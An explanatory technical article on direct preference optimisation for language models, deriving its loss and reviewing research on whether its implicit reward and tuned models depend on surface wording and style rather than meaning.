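# Direct preference optimisation and the robustness of language models to changes of style

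## How DPO works and what robustness to style means

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO does not need the separate scoring model, and developers of open models widely adopted it.

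Style here means the words, spelling, register, dialect, layout and length in which someone expresses a given content. The same request can arrive as a polite email or as a text message in dialect, and the same answer can be short and plain or long and full of bullet points. If DPO makes a model depend more on style and less on meaning, it will work less well for people whose writing differs from the training data. Few studies measure this effect directly, and most of those use models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, so much of the debate relies on inference from how DPO works.

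### From base model to assistant

A language model starts as a base model. During pretraining, a network learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. If the text is a question, the model may well produce four more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text.

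Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers train the model to reproduce good answers to instructions, which teaches it to reply instead of just continuing the text. Preference tuning follows, and DPO is one way of doing it. Many developers then add reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical recipe.

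In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) followed that order for a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage. In their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the SFT checkpoint's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 43.9 to 50.6, but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows explicit instructions, from 77.9 to 75.9. The reinforcement learning that followed raised the IFEval score to 88.2. A finished model's score on any test, including a test of style, therefore reflects the combined effects of several stages.

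The order of the training stages is not fixed. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) put reinforcement learning before DPO, then gave their 8-billion-parameter model another short stage of training to bring it into line with a published charter of principles. Some developers leave DPO out. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used reinforcement learning against a reward model for the preference stage, so that the model would train on answers it had just written (online training) rather than on a fixed set (offline training). Ettinger and colleagues remark that most recent efforts to build reasoning models had skipped preference tuning.

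In the original method, people create the preference pairs by comparing two answers that the SFT model wrote. Current practice relies more on other models. For their reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took each chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and each rejected answer from a much weaker model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters. Further SFT on the strong model's answers had made their own model worse, but the same answers became useful when paired with bad ones. To build their fixed dataset, Xu and colleagues had 24 models of very different sizes answer each prompt and a judge model score the answers, then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. In both cases the model learns from the difference between the two answers, and neither procedure limits that difference to substance.

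### The loss, step by step

The derivation of DPO begins with the objective that RLHF already used. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives to answer y after prompt x, and r(x, y) for a reward, a number that expresses how good the answer is. The goal is a model that earns high reward without straying far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, usually the SFT checkpoint:

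$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability and the reference model's probability, averaged over the answers that the tuned model generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. A larger beta penalises this difference more heavily.

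This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by minus beta turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and a little algebra then moves the reward inside the logarithm. What remains is a KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that π cannot affect. Since a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, that particular distribution is the best model:

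$$\pi^{*}(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is impractical to compute, so the formula had been of limited practical use.

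Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of how people choose between two options. It puts the probability that someone prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards counts. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Put the model under training, π_θ, in the place of the ideal one, ask that it make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

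$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to beta times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. RLHF uses an explicit reward model, a separate scorer that takes the model's internal representation of an answer as input and outputs one number. DPO instead calculates the reward from the language model's own probabilities.

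Those probabilities are for exact sequences of tokens. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). A paraphrase is a different sequence, so it has its own probability.

In the closed-form solution, a smaller beta allows larger departures from the reference model. Suppose one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's. With beta at 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the better answer by about 2.7; with beta at 0.5, by about 1.2. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a sweep of beta in which low values let the model drift aggressively, while very high values could hold it back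 from learning a strict output format.

Comparing beta across papers is risky, because variants of the loss use it on different scales. Xu and colleagues set it to 25 in one DPO stage and 0.1 in another. The loss in the first stage divides each log ratio by the length of the answer, so for a 250-token answer both settings multiply the log ratio by 0.1.

### A worked example

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers in a preference pair a log probability of −50. (Log probabilities of whole answers are large negative numbers because they add up over many tokens.) Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69.

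After some training, the chosen answer's log probability has risen to −48 and the rejected answer's has fallen to −55. The implicit rewards are now 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. The margin between them is 0.7, the modelled preference probability is σ(0.7) = 0.67, and the loss is −log 0.67 = 0.40. The chosen answer is now about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected one about 150 times less likely. With beta at 0.5 instead of 0.1, a gap of 1.4 between the two log ratios would have produced the same margin as the gap of 7 does here.

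The pair also has less influence on further training. Each pair's contribution to the gradient, which determines how the model's weights change, is scaled by a factor σ(−margin). For this pair, the factor was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.33. It approaches zero for pairs that the model confidently orders correctly, so pairs that the model orders wrongly have more influence.

If the log probability of the chosen answer instead falls from −50 to −52 and that of the rejected answer falls from −50 to −59, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −0.9. The margin is again 0.7 and the loss is again 0.40, although the model has become less likely to write the answer that people preferred. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this happening in a run on 100 pairs with GPT-2 Medium, a small older model. The average log probability of the chosen answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3,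 but the run still succeeded by the measure that DPO optimises because that of the rejected answers fell further, from −258.9 to −436.9.

The loss can also mislead when the reference model favours the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer −60 and the rejected answer −50, and training moves them to −58 and −55. The changes are the same as in the first case, so the loss is still 0.40, but the model remains about twenty times more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation in general and proves that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the reference model does not lean too strongly towards the rejected answers. If it does, a model can improve on the reference model, which is what the DPO loss measures, and still give the rejected answer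 a higher probability than the chosen one.

Another weakness of DPO is that its closed-form solution assumes the model can represent any distribution over answers. Real networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, illustrate the problem with a toy model that has three answers and one adjustable parameter. Any change that makes the second-best answer more likely makes the best one less likely. If the data mostly compare the second-best answer with the worst, DPO ends up favouring the second-best answer and the average reward drops below where it started, even with unlimited, noise-free preference data. What the model learns therefore depends on which comparisons are most common in the dataset.

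*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the loss constrains the margin between two answers but not how probability shifts among all the others. This is the loss's most important gap for style, because a reworded version of the chosen answer is one of those others. The network may well generalise from the chosen answer to the reworded one, but the loss does not require it to.

### Three things called robustness to style

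Researchers use the phrase "robust to style" for at least three different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

One meaning of robustness to style is that a model behaves stably when the style of the prompt changes. A user who asks for the boiling point of ethanol in slang should get the same temperature as one who asks in textbook English. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, calls this paraphrase invariance and notes that current models often lack it: results can vary with the wording and format of a prompt even when its meaning stays the same. Researchers can also look for this property inside the network. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) separates changes of meaning from "nuisance" changes, which alter only surface form, and defines invariance as a paraphrase leaving the model's internal representation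 of the text roughly unchanged.

Robustness can also mean ranking answers correctly when their style changes. The model acts as a judge, and it should still score a right answer above a wrong one after someone rewrites them. *reWordBench* (2025) tests explicit reward models in this way, on the principle that an ideal scorer gives similar scores to versions with the same meaning. Researchers can test a DPO-tuned model similarly because it has an implicit reward. The test measures how the model scores answers, so a model that ranks restyled answers badly may still write good ones.

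The remaining property is the ability to write in the style a task calls for, such as that of a legal notice or a bedtime story. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes an experiment in which models continued human texts from many genres, in English and Czech, and researchers compared the style of the continuations with that of the originals. Base models generally matched the genres better than instruction-tuned models did. This hints that something after pretraining weakens this ability, but instruction-tuned models have usually been through several stages of training, so the comparison cannot show whether DPO is responsible. The related *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that some models reproduced the original style very closely, given the right prompt and settings, so the loss is not inevitable.

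These properties can conflict. A model that answered every prompt in the same flat, bureaucratic style would be stable when prompts were restyled, but useless for tasks that need a different style, such as writing bedtime stories.

Some sensitivity to style is desirable. A formal letter deserves a formal reply, and someone who asks a one-line question often wants a one-line answer. Ranking should also take some account of style. In an example from the reWordBench paper, wrapping an answer in quotation marks keeps the meaning but arguably makes the style worse, so a slightly lower score would be fair. The useful target is style invariance, which from here on means that behaviour which should depend only on meaning stays the same when surface form changes. Someone has to decide which behaviour that covers. In a medical answer it clearly includes the dose but not the greeting, and the amount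 of explanation is open to argument.

### Measuring what DPO does

The simplest measure of robustness to style is the style gap, which is a model's score on the familiar style minus its score on the changed style, with the task kept as similar as possible. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly in standard English and 50% of the same questions in a dialect, its style gap is 10 points.

A DPO-tuned model may have had the same gap, or a bigger one, before DPO, so the gap alone does not show that DPO caused it. DPO's effect is the gap after DPO minus the gap after SFT, and a positive number means that the gap widened. The invented figures below illustrate this.

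| | Familiar style | Changed style | Style gap | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 60 | 50 | 10 | |
| After DPO, case A | 75 | 58 | 17 | +7 |
| After DPO, case B | 54 | 50 | 4 | −6 |

In case A, DPO improved accuracy in both styles, from 50% to 58% in the changed style, but the gap widened by 7 points because the familiar style improved more. In case B, the gap shrank only because the model got worse at the familiar style, with no gain in the changed style. Case A is the better checkpoint to release, though its wider gap is a concern for anyone asking whether DPO increases dependence on surface form. Both readings are legitimate, so a study should report all four scores as well as the difference. The gap is also subject to ceiling effects, since a model at 95% in the familiar style has little room left to improve there and its gap will tend to close whatever the training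 does.

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones. The DPO model won about 61% of comparisons on Reddit and 36% on news, a drop of 25 points. A model trained by RLHF went from 57% to 26%, a drop of 31. This is early evidence that DPO generalises to new kinds of text no worse than RLHF. The results don't show whether DPO widened the gap between Reddit and news, because the paper leaves out the necessary comparison, a news score for the SFT model. The switch from Reddit to news also changes the subject matter along with the style.

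The right baseline is the checkpoint from which DPO started. In Olmo 3 that is the SFT checkpoint, but in Apertus 1.5 it is a checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning, so subtracting the SFT gap there would attribute the effects of both stages to DPO. Even with the right baseline, the result describes DPO's effect only after one particular sequence of earlier training. To address this, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order. It studied values, but the same design would apply directly to style.

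An average can also hide instability. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording the questions produced no detectable change in accuracy, but between 8% and 23% of the individual answers changed. About as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A study of style invariance therefore needs to count changed answers as well as correct ones.

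There are four competing views about what such measurements should find, and why. The first is that the DPO objective itself ties a model to wording, because the implicit reward is assigned to exact sequences of tokens. The second is that sensitivity to style comes from the preference data, in which chosen answers often differ from rejected ones in length, layout and tone as well as in quality. The third is that pretraining and SFT largely determine how a model handles unfamiliar style, and DPO changes comparatively little. The fourth and most optimistic view is that DPO can teach style invariance if developers build pairs in which style varies and only meaning decides the label.

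## The view that the DPO objective ties a model to wording

DPO rewards an answer through the probability of its exact tokens, so training may teach a model more about particular words than about what they mean. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this view in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They studied DPO as a way of ranking answers and concluded that its implicit reward depends more on surface wording than an explicit reward model does, even when both come from the same language model and data. They reworded the answers but not the prompts, so their results don't directly show how a DPO-tuned model writes or how it responds to a reworded prompt.

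### The gap that needed explaining

The puzzle came from an earlier comparison by Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference pairs, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds were similarly accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The gap was modest, with the implicit model's accuracy 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 at most.

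Lin and colleagues also tried changing the prompts and the answers separately. To change the answers, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a large dataset of chat preferences, and had Llama-3-8B models write new answers, which GPT-4 ranked. To change the prompts, they moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, as Rafailov and colleagues had done. The implicit reward did worse in both tests. Neither test isolates style, since the content changes along with the wording.

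The gap was hard to explain because the two kinds of reward model can start from the same network, train on the same pairs and minimise the same loss.

### How the two rewards differ

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers usually written h. It then multiplies h by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token. An explicit reward model replaces this matrix with a single row u, called a linear head. It processes the prompt and the whole answer, takes the final representation, and outputs

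$$r_{\mathrm{EX}}(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The implicit reward still uses the unembedding matrix, and it sums the log probability ratios of the answer's tokens.

To find out why this last step matters, Razin and colleagues asked how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other answer ȳ, to some prompt x̄, that the model has not trained on. They simplified the problem by holding the hidden representations fixed, so that only the linear head or the unembedding matrix changes. For the explicit reward the change is

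$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{EX}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model gets the training pair right. The new answer gains if its representation is closer to that of the chosen answer y_w than to that of the rejected answer y_l. Its words affect this only through the representation. Since representations tend to encode meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen answer should usually gain too.

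The implicit reward changes in a more complicated way. Every token in the new answer interacts with every token in the two training answers:

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{IM}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\, g\,\beta^2\Big(\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_w)\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y_{w,<l}}\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_l)\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y_{l,<l}}\rangle\Big)$$

Each inner product now compares the text before one token with the text before another, and carries a coefficient ρ between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens themselves. For a token a in the new answer and a token b in a training answer, the coefficient is

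$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-p(a\,|\,\text{context of }b)-p(b\,|\,\text{context of }a)+\text{overlap}$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. The overlap is the inner product of the model's next-token probabilities in the two contexts. When the tokens match, ρ is positive and the update works much as it does for an explicit reward. When they differ, ρ can be negative, and the update then moves the new answer's reward in the wrong direction if the contexts are similar.

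Suppose in both contexts the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "sure" 40% and "well" 10%. The overlap is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the chosen answer contains "yes", a new answer with "yes" in the same place gets a coefficient of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. A new answer with "sure" there gets 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. The near-synonym's coefficient is negative because the two words are alternatives for the same place in the sentence, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. These figures cover only the chosen answer's half of the update. The rejected answer contributes terms with the opposite sign, and a long answer has thousands of such pairings, so the total can be positive or negative.

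### A theorem about unseen words

Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward cannot generalise to new words in one simplified case. They assume that representations stay fixed, that every training answer is a single token, that both the implicit and explicit reward models can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. The test answers are also single tokens, none of which appeared as an answer in training. Under these conditions, both models reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50%, the same as guessing, throughout training. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every test pair that is ranked correctly by the linear head with the smallest norm among those that score each chosen training answer at least 1 point above its rejected partner.

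A four-word example shows how a preference learned in one wording can fail to carry over to another. The prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, training prefers "yes" to "no", and the test pair is "certainly" against "nope". The reference model gives "yes" and "no" 40% each, and "certainly" and "nope" 10% each. Training raises the score of "yes" and lowers the score of "no" by equal amounts, but it doesn't change the matrix rows for "certainly" and "nope", because neither word occurs in the training data. If the two changes are +1 and −1, the probabilities become 75.8% for "yes", 10.3% for "no", and 7.0% for each of the other two. The probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" have fallen by the same factor, so with beta at 0.1 each has an implicit reward of −0.036. This tie counts as half right, and more training doesn't break it.

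Each word can now be represented by two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for formality: "yes" is (1, 0), "no" is (−1, 0), "certainly" is (0.9, 0.8) and "nope" is (−0.9, −0.5). The shortest head that separates "yes" from "no" by 1 point is (0.5, 0), which gives "certainly" a score of 0.45 and "nope" −0.45. The explicit reward ranks this second pair correctly without having trained on either word, but only because the representations already group words by agreement. If they had recorded only formality, the explicit reward would have learnt nothing useful about agreement.

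The argument depends heavily on these assumptions. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and share many common words with the training data. Fixing the representations also rules out one way DPO could generalise. In ordinary training the prompt's representation moves too, towards the matrix row for "yes" and away from the row for "no". Any word whose row points in the same direction then gains, so "certainly" could pull ahead of "nope" if its row resembles that of "yes". Razin and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the assumption adds terms that are harder to interpret, and rely on experiments to show that these terms don't cancel the effect.

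### Testing reworded answers

In a tightly controlled test, Razin and colleagues took statements that a model can agree or disagree with from the Persona dataset. They wrote four answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained reward models on 80 prompts, then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". They repeated this with four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, updating all the parameters in training.

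Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On the paraphrases the explicit reward still scored 100%, while the implicit reward scored 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones. Different learning rates and values of beta gave similar results.

A score of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward had learnt something that made it rank the paraphrases backwards. The negative coefficients are one explanation, and the choice of sentences may be another. Both of the agreeing paraphrases start with "My", and in training only disagreeing answers started with that word. A model that had learnt to penalise this opening would get nearly every paraphrase wrong. It would still be depending on surface form, but the 2% would then be the result of a few handwritten sentences and a poor guide to how implicit rewards handle ordinary paraphrases.

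Razin and colleagues ran a more realistic test with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs until both had over 99% accuracy on the training data. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in each of 200 test pairs, once in English with as little overlap in wording as possible, once in French and once in Spanish. They checked 40 of the English paraphrases by hand, and 39 had kept their meaning. They also tested the models on maths and code, and ran a second version of the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of right and wrong solutions to maths problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

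| Training data | Test answers | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Paraphrased in English | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| | Translated into French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| | Translated into Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| | Average of the three rewordings | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, new problems | 97.1 | 97.2 |
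| | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward ranked reworded answers more accurately than the implicit reward in all three versions, but it was also 10.6 points ahead on the original wording. Rewording lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 8.7 points on average and the implicit reward's by 4.4, so the implicit reward was less sensitive as measured by the style gap defined earlier.

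The translations account for that difference. They lowered the explicit reward's score by about 10 points and the implicit reward's by about 3, whereas English paraphrasing lowered both by between 6 and 7. But the implicit reward started closer to the 50% that guessing scores, so after English paraphrasing it kept a little over half of its advantage over guessing, while the explicit reward kept about three quarters. This comparison is the closest to a change of style, and it supports the view that the implicit reward is more tied to wording, though much less strongly than the Persona test does.

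Razin and colleagues attribute the 10.6-point gap to wording, because the test answers express similar kinds of content in words that the model did not train on. But new answers also differ in substance, so the implicit reward may just learn less from the same data. The maths and code results count against that explanation, since a generally weaker scorer should not come out ahead there. The implicit reward led on the RewardBench maths and code pairs, but the two scorers were level on RewardMATH.

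The RewardMATH experiment avoids the problem of unequal starting points, because both rewards scored about 97% on new problems from the training dataset. On maths problems from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. Razin and colleagues treat the move between the two maths datasets as a change of wording, but nobody rewrote the solutions to keep the meaning fixed, so they may differ in other ways. After training on UltraFeedback, the ranking on the same RewardBench maths pairs was reversed, with the implicit reward scoring 73.7% and the explicit reward 51.3%.

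### Other explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward can learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones without its language model learning to write correct ones. The reward can put every correct answer a margin δ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). If δ and β are both 0.1, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer would still almost never write one. This counts against the explanation, suspected by some researchers, that the implicit reward does worse because its language model must learn to write good answers, while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them.

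They confirmed this with a puzzle about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On networks outside the training data, the implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit reward's 98.0%, but the same model wrote no valid routes.

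Razin and colleagues also tested two smaller differences between the rewards, and neither explained the gap. The implicit reward uses the representations of every token in an answer, while the explicit reward uses only the last token's, so they built an explicit reward that averages over all the representations. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log probability, so they built a version without a reference model.

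A third kind of reward model prompts the language model to say whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This model also relies on token probabilities, but it scored 66.6% on the reworded UltraFeedback answers and 91.8% on the RewardBench maths problems, much closer to the explicit reward model's scores. The problem therefore seems to come from scoring an answer by the probability of its own tokens.

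### Where the probability goes

A reward model only ranks answers, but DPO also changes what a model writes. The previous section described a run in which the chosen answers became less likely during DPO, even though the loss fell. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement occurs on test data as well as on the training pairs.

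Razin, Malladi and colleagues produced both kinds with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as low as 3%. Much of the lost probability went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front, so the answer changed in form but kept its meaning. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

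They explain the second result geometrically. Training moves the prompt's representation in the direction of the chosen word's matrix row minus the rejected word's row. In a simple example, each row has two numbers, the first for negation and the second for how well the word suits a yes-or-no question. If the chosen word "No" is (1, 1) and the rejected word "Never" is (1.2, 0), the difference is (−0.2, 1). Most of the negation has cancelled out, leaving a push towards words that suit a yes-or-no question. A small step in this direction raises the score of "No" in proportion to 0.8. If "Yes" is (−1, 1), its score rises in proportion to 1.2, so it gains on "No", the word that training was supposed to favour.

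The same thing can happen with full answers if the model represents the chosen and rejected ones similarly. Razin, Malladi and colleagues devised a score for this similarity and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores. Edit distance, which measures how much of the text differs, did not predict the fall. So displacement depends on how similarly the model represents the two answers, which can't be judged reliably from how much wording they share.

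Displacement can be harmful. Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the fall. The researchers also note that DPO usually improves models on general tasks, which suggests that displacement is often benign.

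In a related phenomenon, the squeezing effect, training that pushes down an already unlikely answer can make the model's favourite answer more likely and all the others less likely, including the one people preferred. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the term as another name for likelihood displacement and proposes a change to the optimiser as a remedy. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 60%, the chosen answer 20%, a paraphrase of the chosen answer 15% and the rejected answer 5%. A training step that only lowers the rejected answer raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. After a step of size 1, the favourite rises to 71%, while the chosen answer falls to 16%, the paraphrase to 11% and the rejected answer to 1%.

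DPO also raises the probability of the chosen answer, which offsets some of this. The offset is incomplete for longer answers. Once the two answers diverge, the model predicts their remaining words in different contexts, so the increases and decreases in probability no longer apply to the same predictions.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed a version of this in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and used five correct answers as chosen and five incorrect answers as rejected, leaving out the model's original most likely answer. DPO made the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. If this happens widely, DPO could strengthen whatever style a model already tends to use. That is an inference from one arithmetic question,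 and Jian and colleagues did not measure style.

The loss allows even stranger outcomes. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compare DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF commonly uses. In their counterexample the reference model writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes answer C. The data contain one pair, in which A beats B. If the tuned model gives A probability a and B probability b, the DPO loss is

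$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The DPO loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is not. This is true of a model that always writes A, and also of one that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. RLHF rules out the second model, because the KL penalty in RLHF becomes infinite when a model writes something that the reference model never would. The DPO loss is the same whether C is a faithful paraphrase of A or nonsense.

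The counterexample shows an outcome that the loss permits but that training does not always produce. Real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, and training on the chosen answer also affects similar answers, which may lead the model to a sensible policy. However, in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised one answer's probability from 11% to 23% even though the data did not cover that answer, while PPO found the best policy.

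Displacement also complicates the idea that DPO ties a model to wording, because a model can shift from "Yes" to "yes", which changes the token but not the meaning. Whether the probabilities of different wordings of an answer rise and fall together depends on the geometry of the model's internal representations.

### From ranking answers to writing them

Razin and colleagues are careful about extending their findings from reward models to the language models that DPO produces. They describe the comparison between implicit and explicit rewards as "closely related to, yet distinct from" the comparison between DPO and RLHF. They say their analysis may suggest that reliance on token-level cues is one reason DPO sometimes does worse, but they did not test this.

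A plausible reason to expect the problem to carry over is that standard DPO gives no feedback on paraphrases outside its fixed dataset, whereas RLHF scores each paraphrase the model writes during training.

Some evidence shows that the quality of a reward model affects the final language model. Lin and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B with DPO, had it answer new prompts, used a reward model to label the answers, and ran DPO again. After two rounds with an explicit reward model as the labeller, the tuned model won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. With the implicit reward as the labeller it won 11.1%, barely more than the 10.1% before the extra rounds. Both versions used DPO throughout, so the experiment shows that better labels help but does not compare DPO with RLHF. It also does not test robustness to changes of style, because AlpacaEval does not vary the style of its prompts.

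Tests of released reward models have given mixed results. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 26 of them on chat prompts and answers altered in ten ways, including typos in the prompt and, in the answer, synonyms, Markdown formatting or translation. They measured how far each change reduced a model's confidence in the better answer. Of the 21 models with a separate scoring head, 17 lost a statistically significant amount of confidence when synonyms replaced key words, and 18 did so after translation. The implicit reward of Tulu-2-DPO-13B showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes.

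That result seems to contradict Razin and colleagues, but another DPO-tuned model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, lost significant confidence under all five changes to the answer. The models also differ in size, training data and starting point. The audit measures lost confidence, so a model that starts with low confidence has little to lose. *Reward Auditor* does show that explicit reward models can also depend heavily on wording.

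*RMGAP* (2026) provides some evidence for this view. It is a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across different preferences, including preferences about style. The implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO averaged 55.4, while four explicit reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models also had different training data, so the gap may have little to do with how they calculate the reward.

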